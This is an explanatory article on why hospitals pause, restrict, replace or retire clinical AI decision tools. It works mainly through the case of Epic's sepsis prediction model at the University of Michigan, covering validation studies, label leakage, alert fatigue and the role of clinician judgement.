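# Hospitals That Scaled Back AI Decision Tools, and the Role of Clinical Judgement

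## AI decision tools in hospitals and what it means to scale them back

Hospitals in general are still adopting artificial intelligence (AI), but some have scaled back particular tools, often while buying others. Nearly a third of nonfederal US acute care hospitals had generative AI, the kind that writes text, in their electronic health records in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* reports that AI kept spreading in 2025 while health systems dropped it for some uses. Health systems continued to drop tools, and Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes technology chiefs giving up those that patients ignored or that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, had made redundant.

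An AI decision tool is software that uses patient data to predict, detect or recommend something relevant to a clinical decision. Even sophisticated billing software does not count. Scaling back a tool means pausing, restricting, replacing or retiring it, or declining to deploy it. Arguments about whether to do so tend to focus on clinical judgement, meaning a clinician's own assessment of a patient, based partly on facts and values that the tool never received.

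### Four kinds of tool

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts hospital AI by what it does rather than by its mathematics, which is sensible for anyone who has to use it. The scheme includes scheduling and staffing software, but four kinds of tool matter for clinical decisions.

Risk scores estimate the chance that something bad will soon happen to a patient, and trigger an alert when that chance is high enough. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California score every patient every hour. Researchers found that the system saves more than 500 lives a year, according to the newspaper Mint. In one case Mint describes, a high score prompted doctors to return to a man with heart failure. The doctors then diagnosed a severe respiratory virus as well and found that he needed steroids.

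Image readers analyse medical images such as X-rays, scans and pathology slides. Some mark a suspicious spot, some move an urgent scan to the top of the radiologist's list, and some now draft the report. Mint reports that the head of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago needs about 45 seconds to check an AI draft, while writing his own report took at least 75 seconds. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision software from the rules for medical devices, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

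Treatment recommenders propose a drug, a care pathway or a set of orders. They are harder to check than the first two kinds. A patient either develops sepsis or does not, so anyone can count a risk score's mistakes afterwards. But whether a patient should have had the harsher of two chemotherapies depends partly on what she wanted from treatment, which her record may not include.

Language models answer clinical questions in ordinary prose. A family doctor in Georgia told Mint that he uses one to look up the current standard of care for conditions he seldom sees, and that he checks its references only about a quarter of the time because it draws only on vetted medical sources. A Mayo Clinic cardiologist asked ChatGPT for published cases of implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery, and it gave him convincing references to studies that did not exist. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,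 replied that its newer models are much more accurate. That may well be true, but a language model's error rate depends on what people ask it, so it has no single rate as a sepsis score does.

The categories of AI tools overlap. For example, Jefferson Health in Philadelphia is testing whether language models can give breast-cancer patients nutrition advice fitted to their cancer stage, other illnesses and budget, a use that makes the language model a treatment recommender.

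### From the record to the order

These tools affect patients only through a series of steps that follow the software's output, and people can stop the process at most of those steps. Sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, is a good example because several hospitals have published their workflows.

1. The record. Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch pulls laboratory values, vital signs, medicines and earlier illnesses from the electronic record every hour, as *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes. A hospital can stop the process here for whole groups of patients by never feeding their data to the model.
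2. The score. The model turns those data into a probability that the patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. This step has no natural stopping point. A mistyped blood pressure goes straight through.
3. The threshold. Somebody has to decide how high a score must be before anything happens. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* makes the point that the choice should depend on beds and staff as well as on the model's accuracy. Raising the threshold stops the weaker alerts for every patient at once.
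4. The alert. Ochsner Health in Louisiana sorted patients into four risk categories and let alerts interrupt staff only for the top two, according to *Alert to Action*. Duke sent its alerts to rapid response nurses for triage, because, as *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* recounts, an earlier system had worn out the frontline staff. Those nurses can stop an alert before it reaches a doctor.
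5. The protocol. At Ochsner a checklist with a running timer supports the care team. In the workflow that *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* sets out, the nurse informs a physician, who reviews the record and rules sepsis in or out on a form. (The Qatari alert follows fixed rules about temperature, heart rate and so on, with no machine learning in it, but the human part of the chain is much the same.)
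6. The order. The physician signs for fluids, antibiotics and tests, or does not. A nurse then has to carry the order out, and can object.

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a tool's output. It can only happen in the last three steps, one patient at a time and often in a hurry. Abdelqader and colleagues imagine a nurse paged at 2 AM about a patient who has no fever and looks well, after the algorithm has produced three sepsis alerts that shift. Scaling back mostly changes the earlier steps, where a committee has time to think and its decisions affect every patient. If clinicians override most of a tool's alerts, the people responsible for those earlier steps should ask whether the alert threshold is right, which is why Abdelqader and colleagues want hospitals to monitor override patterns.

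### How to measure a tool

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Both measures group patients by whether they have the condition, which a nurse responding to a flag does not yet know. She needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is.

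Take an invented ward of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, and a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The tool flags 40 of the 50 septic patients. It also flags 95 of the 950 others. Of 135 alerts, 40 are right, so the PPV is about 30%. Now move the same tool to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. It flags 8 of them and 99 of the rest, and the PPV falls to 7.5%, although sensitivity and specificity have not moved. In general

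PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition.

A tool with a low PPV can still be worth keeping. When Northwestern ran an AI review on a million scans, the software picked out 70 that humans had not flagged, and physicians decided that five of those needed more follow-up, a PPV of 7% for the extra flags. But 65 unnecessary second looks across a million scans added very little work, and five patients got follow-up that they would otherwise have missed. The same PPV would be harder to justify for an alarm that interrupts a nurse several times a night.

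Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Because the AUROC covers all possible thresholds at once, it doesn't show how many alerts a ward will get at the threshold the hospital picks. It also doesn't show whether one in five patients given a predicted risk of 20% actually has the condition. An AUROC is also hard to judge without a comparison. Abdelqader and colleagues remark that 0.85 is less impressive when the existing score reaches 0.83 and is free.

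All these figures depend on which patients the testers used. External validation means testing a tool on patients from outside the data it learned from, ideally by people other than its maker. Tests on held-back data from the original source almost always make a tool look better than it is. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at the next, which is a reason for each hospital to test tools locally. Before starting a pilot, Ochsner spent six months checking Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and found that it performed no worse there than in Epic's larger population.

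### What changes after launch

A good test result can also go out of date because of dataset shift, a change in patients or practice that makes a tool's earlier performance a poor guide to its present one. The cause may be a new disease, or equally a new laboratory machine or a different habit of filling in forms. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point out that hospitals have long relied by default on user complaints to discover such problems. Complaints are much worse at catching slow failures than sudden ones. Gena Lawday, a quality chief in the UVA Health system, warns in *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review) that clinicians may see only a gradual loss of reliability, with no clear failure to report.

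The review *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an investigation of 128 pairings of models and datasets from several fields, in which performance degraded in 91%. It cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, and it treats decline as a risk to watch for, not a certainty.

The way staff respond to a tool also changes. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts when too many of them are false or unhelpful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when one's own assessment would have been better. These are opposite mistakes, and the same doctor can make both in a single shift. Reducing alert fatigue may increase automation bias, because staff who see fewer false alerts have better reason to trust the remaining ones, including those that are wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers over-reliance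 a particular danger when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill through relying on a tool to do the work. The loss matters when the tool fails or goes offline, or when somebody needs to notice that the tool is wrong. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have started to add safeguards against it. One laboratory director in New York told Mint that he and his colleagues reach their own diagnosis before they consult the AI. This keeps the skill in use but gives up most of the time the tool might have saved.

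### Five ways of scaling back

Pausing a tool means switching it off temporarily. Mount Sinai in New York paused an Epic feature that drafts replies to patients' messages, after doctors tried it for a few weeks and found the drafts needed too much rewriting. In one case, the system told a patient who had asked for a walker or cane that it could not help.

A hospital that restricts a tool keeps it but narrows its use. It may use the tool for fewer patients, give fewer staff access, or have the tool make suggestions where it used to act on its own. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) treats a tool's autonomy as adjustable and advises hospitals to adjust it carefully. Much scaling back is probably of this kind, and the news rarely covers it.

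Replacement means swapping the tool for a rival product or a later version of the same one. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe replacements at UW Health in Wisconsin that used a different algorithm, a retrained model or a new prediction target. They count these as successes of monitoring.

Retirement means permanently withdrawing a tool. Liao and colleagues use the word only for tools that worked but that the hospital no longer needs, and they treat removal for errors or poor performance separately. Their example is a model that predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and no longer needed the predictions. In everyday use, "retirement" covers both cases, so readers can't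 tell from the word alone whether a tool worked.

Refusal to deploy happens before a tool reaches patients. UW Health stopped one application at this stage because it did not perform well enough in testing. Other refusals cover a whole type of use. Bruce (2026) collects examples of these from technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*.

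Of the five, the pause is the easiest to read too much into, because a hospital with good safety habits pauses a tool first and investigates afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories set stop thresholds in advance and suspend a tool when safety is threatened, before anybody knows whether the fault lies in the model, the scanner or the staining of the slides. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, want each tool to have a pause plan and a substitute workflow ready before it goes live. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, finds that health systems are doing much the same. These preparations make a tool easy to pause, so people do it on slight suspicion.

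Suppose, for illustration, that one tool in five is bad, and that a cautious hospital pauses 80% of its bad tools and 40% of its sound ones. Only a third of the tools it pauses are then bad. A hospital that never measures its tools might pause none of them, but that wouldn't make them any better. The same caution applies to Mount Sinai's pause. Epic said that a small minority of hospitals had paused the feature, while about 1,700 had received it. Epic is the vendor, and hospitals that have the feature may not find it useful, but its account suggests that the pause may reflect Mount Sinai's doctors and patients as much as the software. What the hospital learns during the pause, and whether it switches the tool back on, is better evidence about the tool than the pause itself.

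### Three claims about human judgement

Amer Saati of Adventist Health says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* that "Safety in AI isn't just about accuracy; it's about accountability," and that technology should enhance human judgement, not replace it. His statement is hard to disagree with, partly because it combines three claims that need quite different support.

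One claim is that clinicians are more accurate than the tool. This is a factual claim, and whether it holds depends on the task, the tool and the clinician. It is false in general. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which a language model working alone beat doctors, whether or not they could consult it. The claim may well be true of a particular sepsis score on a particular ward, and hospitals can use the measures above to find out.

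Another view is that clinicians should have the final say. People often defend this on grounds of accuracy, but it doesn't require clinicians to be more accurate than the tool overall. A doctor who does worse than the score on average may still be right to overrule it when she knows something it doesn't include, such as that the patient's heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs. But she may also overrule correct scores, so overrides do more good than harm only if clinicians can tell correct scores from wrong ones often enough. Better predictions can't settle every decision, because whether a frail patient should have an operation depends partly on what he wants. Giving clinicians the final say also doesn't ensure that they use it. Joyce and colleagues call human review a common safeguard but not a foolproof one, because automation bias can lead reviewers to approve the tool's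 output without scrutiny.

The remaining claim is that clinicians should be accountable for the result. They largely are already. Abdelqader and colleagues observe that clinicians are accountable whether they follow a recommendation or override it, typically without a full view of the model's logic, while vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. Accountability, unlike accuracy, depends on the clinician having the final say, since it seems unfair to blame someone for a decision she had no real power to change. Abdelqader and colleagues warn against tools that shift liability to clinicians without giving them meaningful control. Liao and colleagues hold that the health system is ultimately accountable for safe deployment. A doctor could reasonably answer for the order she signed, and the hospital for the threshold that triggered the alert.

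## The Epic sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 and later turned them back on. By November 2024, it had replaced the underlying model with Epic's newer version. Michigan researchers tested both versions and published the results, so outsiders can compare the hospital's decisions with how well the tool worked.

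### Sepsis and the first Epic model

Sepsis accounts for nearly a million hospital stays a year in the United States, and 12.5% to 15% of patients with it die in the hospital, according to *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021). The first treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and patients who get them early are less likely to die.

It is hard to recognise which patients need treatment. The NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, lists fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count among the common signs of sepsis, all of which also occur in other conditions. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor who helped run the hospital's tests of the model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing.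 Waiting for certainty delays treatment, but treating every patient with a fever means giving antibiotics to many people who don't need them. US hospitals also want help because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

Epic released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, inside the record system that many hospitals already used, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The method was penalised logistic regression, which is old and fairly simple. It estimates a patient's risk p as

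p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is a fact from the record, such as the patient's age or a laboratory value, and each b is a weight that the model learned from past patients. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure counts large weights as a cost. This pushes the weights of unhelpful facts towards zero and makes the model less likely to learn the quirks of its training patients.

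The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculated it about every 15 minutes. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The hospital's operations committee chose this threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

### The pause in April 2020

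Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", Singh recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's committee for clinical AI then decided to switch them off.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later tested the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Between the week that began 21 days before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and the week that began 21 days after it, total daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of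 patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and two weeks later it was 23%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which explains part of this. Patients who come in for planned operations rarely trigger sepsis alerts, so their absence raised the share of patients with alerts. But it couldn't have raised the total number, so the new patients must have been triggering alerts at a much higher rate.

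Singh offers two reasons for the increase in alerts in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The COVID-19 patients were sicker, and dataset shift may also have contributed, since the model had learned from patients who did not have the new disease. If sicker patients were the whole explanation, many of the extra alerts might have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it isn't possible to tell from their count. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. The model may therefore have ranked patients by risk about as well as before, even though a score of 6 no longer indicated the same level of risk.

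Pausing the alerts might have made sense even if they had been correct. Hospitals had built their sepsis protocols mainly for bacterial infections, which antibiotics treat, and COVID-19 is viral. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 went to intensive care or died, so staff hardly needed an alert to know that these patients were in danger. The hospital paused the alerts to manage workload in an emergency, and it could decide to do so without knowing how accurate the model was.

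In June 2021, 14 months after the pause, the hospital's researchers published their finding that the model was inaccurate, which concerned patients from before the pandemic. News accounts sometimes conflate this finding with the pause, as Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* does.

### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the septic patients, about two thirds.

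Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis and about 180 would trigger an alert. The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it would flag about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 157 | 773 | 930 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 alerts, 23 are correct, a PPV of 13% (the difference from 12% is due to rounding). A patient's chance of sepsis is 7% before the model runs. An alert raises it to 13% and the absence of one lowers it to just under 6%, so even a nurse who fully trusted the figures would not have learned much from either result.

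Most of the 23 correct alerts were also for patients doctors were already treating. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000 hospitalisations and one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would suit doctors and ward nurses better. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic's description of thresholds is fair, but it doesn't excuse the model's poor performance. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have removed some of the 157 false alerts, but also some of the 23 correct ones, when the model was already missing two thirds of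 cases. The AUROC of 0.63 measures performance across all possible thresholds.

Epic had a stronger argument about the 183 patients. It said that in real use the model would probably have identified them when staff might otherwise have missed them. If checking an alert takes five minutes, checking 38 alerts to find one of those patients takes a little over three hours of staff time, which is not much for finding someone with untreated sepsis. But this calculation holds only if a nurse checks the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as the first, which alert fatigue makes unlikely.

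A hospital also has to compare the model with what it would use instead, often an older alert that follows simple rules. Epic's nursing director claims in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a common rule-based score, while finding more of the septic ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, an independent study published in 2023 found that the model was more accurate than older scores at high thresholds but missed more true cases than SIRS and flagged patients later.

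Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition. But he objected that a model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases.

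### How a doctor's order can look like a prediction

Suppose a man with a fever has a risk score of 2 at noon. At 2:00 p.m., his doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and blood cultures. At 2:15, the model recalculates his score with the antibiotic order as one of its inputs. If that input multiplies the odds of sepsis by five, and the score is read as a percentage, his score rises from 2 to 9, which is past Michigan's threshold, although nothing in his body has changed. At 3:00, his blood tests show failing organs, and he meets the formal definition of sepsis.

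A researcher who counts every score before 3:00 will record a correct prediction, made 45 minutes early. But the doctor was 15 minutes ahead of the model, so the alert gave her no new information.

Statisticians call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the inputs. Kamran and colleagues tested for it using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the scores from late in a patient's stay. The last time, they kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician is already considering sepsis.

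| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.87 is good, and 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives 53% as the lowest figure, which covers only scores from before blood cultures.) The difference between the last two rows matters for most patients, because in 84.8% of septic hospitalisations a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

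The fall may also have a cause other than leakage. Less information is available about any patient early in a stay, so any model should do worse then. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model's drop of 0.09 is more than half of Epic's 0.15, and perhaps the remaining 0.06 reflects the Epic model's dependence on clinicians. That effect is smaller than the table first suggests, but Epic's model still ended up with a lower AUROC than the model without orders.

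Differences in the time allowed for each patient may also help to explain how an AUROC came out below 0.5. The researchers took each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A septic patient might have only a few hours before the first order, whereas a patient without sepsis might have days to reach a high score by chance. This doesn't make the early alerts any more useful, since 95% of them were for patients who never developed sepsis during their stay.

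The result supports an argument for keeping clinical judgement central even if doctors are no better than software at prediction. The model's accuracy came partly from clinicians who had noticed something and acted on it. If they came to rely on the alert and waited for it before ordering cultures or antibiotics, those orders would come later, so the score would rise later and the alert would become less useful. On this view, a hospital that uses such a tool has to preserve clinicians' habit of suspecting sepsis on their own, because the tool's accuracy partly depends on it.

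This criticism may apply only to a badly designed model. A developer doesn't have to use antibiotic orders as an input, and a model that uses only vital signs and laboratory results might spot sepsis before anyone suspects it. Epic's second version is a reasonable test of that idea.

### The rebuilt model

Epic had begun to release a new version by 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes documents showing that Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began to recommend training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition hadn't existed when it developed the first model. The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small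 decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it.

Michigan resumed the alerts before it had the updated model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four health systems in the study, including Michigan, were using the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one. Michigan's study period for the new model began on November 11, 2024, so the hospital was still using the original well after its own researchers had published an AUROC of 0.63 for it. Citing the pause as a hospital's rejection of AI leaves out Michigan's return to the original model and its later switch to the new one.

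The 2026 study covered 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency department visits. The other health systems were Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. At each health system, the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of septic patients, then counted the resulting false alerts.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
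|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new model did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% on the same encounters. More importantly for the leakage argument, the new model's performance barely fell when the researchers discarded scores that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so hours before the first such order. Its accuracy therefore does not depend mainly on doctors' existing suspicions, and the reply rebuts any general claim that sepsis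 models can only detect what clinicians already suspect.

A narrower version of the argument still holds because of how the study identified sepsis. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but was never treated for infection, the study would count her as not having it and record any alert from the model as false. Researchers can use this definition to show that the model finds cases before clinicians do, but not to measure how well it finds cases that clinicians miss entirely, which are the patients who stand to gain most.

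The lead times also need careful interpretation. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before a patient meets that definition may therefore still be late by clinicians' standards. The lead over clinicians' first order is a better measure, but it covers only the patients the model caught. The study also left out patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because the developer advises against using scores from that hour unless one is available. These patients made up 30.1% of septic patients at Michigan.

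False alerts remain common. At the study's sepsis rate of 4.1% and specificity of 83%, the new model would flag 25 of the 41 septic patients in 1,000 encounters at Michigan, along with 163 of the others. Staff would therefore get 188 alerts to find 25 cases. About the same share of alerts was correct in the 2021 study, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different kinds of patient. At Michigan, the new model catches 60% of cases, up from a third with the old model, while producing roughly the same number of alerts.

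Michigan also had the lowest AUROC of the four systems, probably because it is a referral centre that takes complicated cases, and many of its patients look unwell in ways that resemble sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, with the first version doing worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The same tool can therefore be a sensible purchase for a community hospital but a poor one for a university hospital. Ochsner's local check, which found that the first version did no worse than in Epic's own population, need not contradict Michigan's results.

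In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question how most studies calculate these figures. They ran the new model silently at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, so its scores couldn't influence staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, as most researchers do, but 0.62 when they judged scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. In the hour-by-hour evaluation, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

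The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because she sees alerts as they come, without knowing which will turn out to be the patient's highest. But Tufts tested the general version of the model, which was not trained on local patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that local training would improve it. The four health systems in the larger study had all trained the model on their own patients, and their AUROC for individual scores over a four-hour horizon was 0.75 to 0.86.

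Hospitals often try to reduce the alert burden by muting further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that muting for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, but the PPV stayed low. At Tufts, it also lowered the AUROC to 0.53. If a patient triggers a false alert and later becomes septic, muting can block the correct alert.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Harris Health in Houston put the original into service in December 2022, after the replacement had come out. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, evaluated the original on 145,885 visits to two of Harris Health's emergency departments. Over a six-hour window, its sensitivity was 14.7% and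 its positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time before sepsis was zero minutes. Michigan's pause got far more attention than other hospitals' continued use of the original model, though that continued use probably affects more patients.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

A sepsis alert helps a patient only if it leads to earlier treatment. None of the validations above measured whether it did, and Wong and colleagues state that their 2026 study was not designed to.

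Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the first model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without using more of them. The mortality figure matches a before-and-after comparison at a single urban trauma centre. In such comparisons, the effects of other improvements in care during the same period can be mistaken for effects of the alert.

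The figure for antibiotics has better support. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, randomly assigned emergency patients at MetroHealth to standard care or standard care plus a flag from the early warning system, which also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the flag group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. Despite its mediocre AUROC in the Michigan validation, the model seems to have helped patients at a hospital where it suited the population and a pharmacist was ready to act on it. But the trial was small, with about 600 patients at one hospital, and Kamran and colleagues cite other research that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with the same model.

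The best-known evidence that a sepsis system can reduce deaths comes from Johns Hopkins, whose researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did, a relative reduction of almost a fifth.

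All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Doctors probably respond faster when a case is clear, and patients with clear cases may do better for reasons other than the faster response. Adjusting for severity can only partly remove this bias. A randomised trial would be more convincing. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system, through a company that sells it.

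Even so, TREWS is a counter-example to the idea that hospitals should leave sepsis to unaided judgement. In a companion study, *Factors driving provider adoption*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) report that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Clinicians did not confirm most of the alerts, but they still seem to have treated some patients sooner than they would have without the system. Staff have much less reason to keep checking alerts when only one in eight is right.

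## A nurse refuses a sepsis alert, and what the bedside adds to a prediction

A nurse who checks a sepsis alert may find that the alert is plausible but the treatment attached to it would be dangerous. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, says this happened to him, as Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported in February 2026.

A few years earlier, Hart was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis while he was still listening to the ambulance report. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and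 could not easily remove extra fluid. He warned that the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one person's account. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that they could not comment on a specific case, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) carries the Associated Press's version from a year earlier, in which the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. A doctor could sensibly order both treatments, but the two versions disagree about whether the patient got any fluid instead of the large dose, which is the point of the story.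 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the episode as a reported claim and gives no date for it. Neither news account names the software, so the alert may have followed fixed rules, as many sepsis alerts do.

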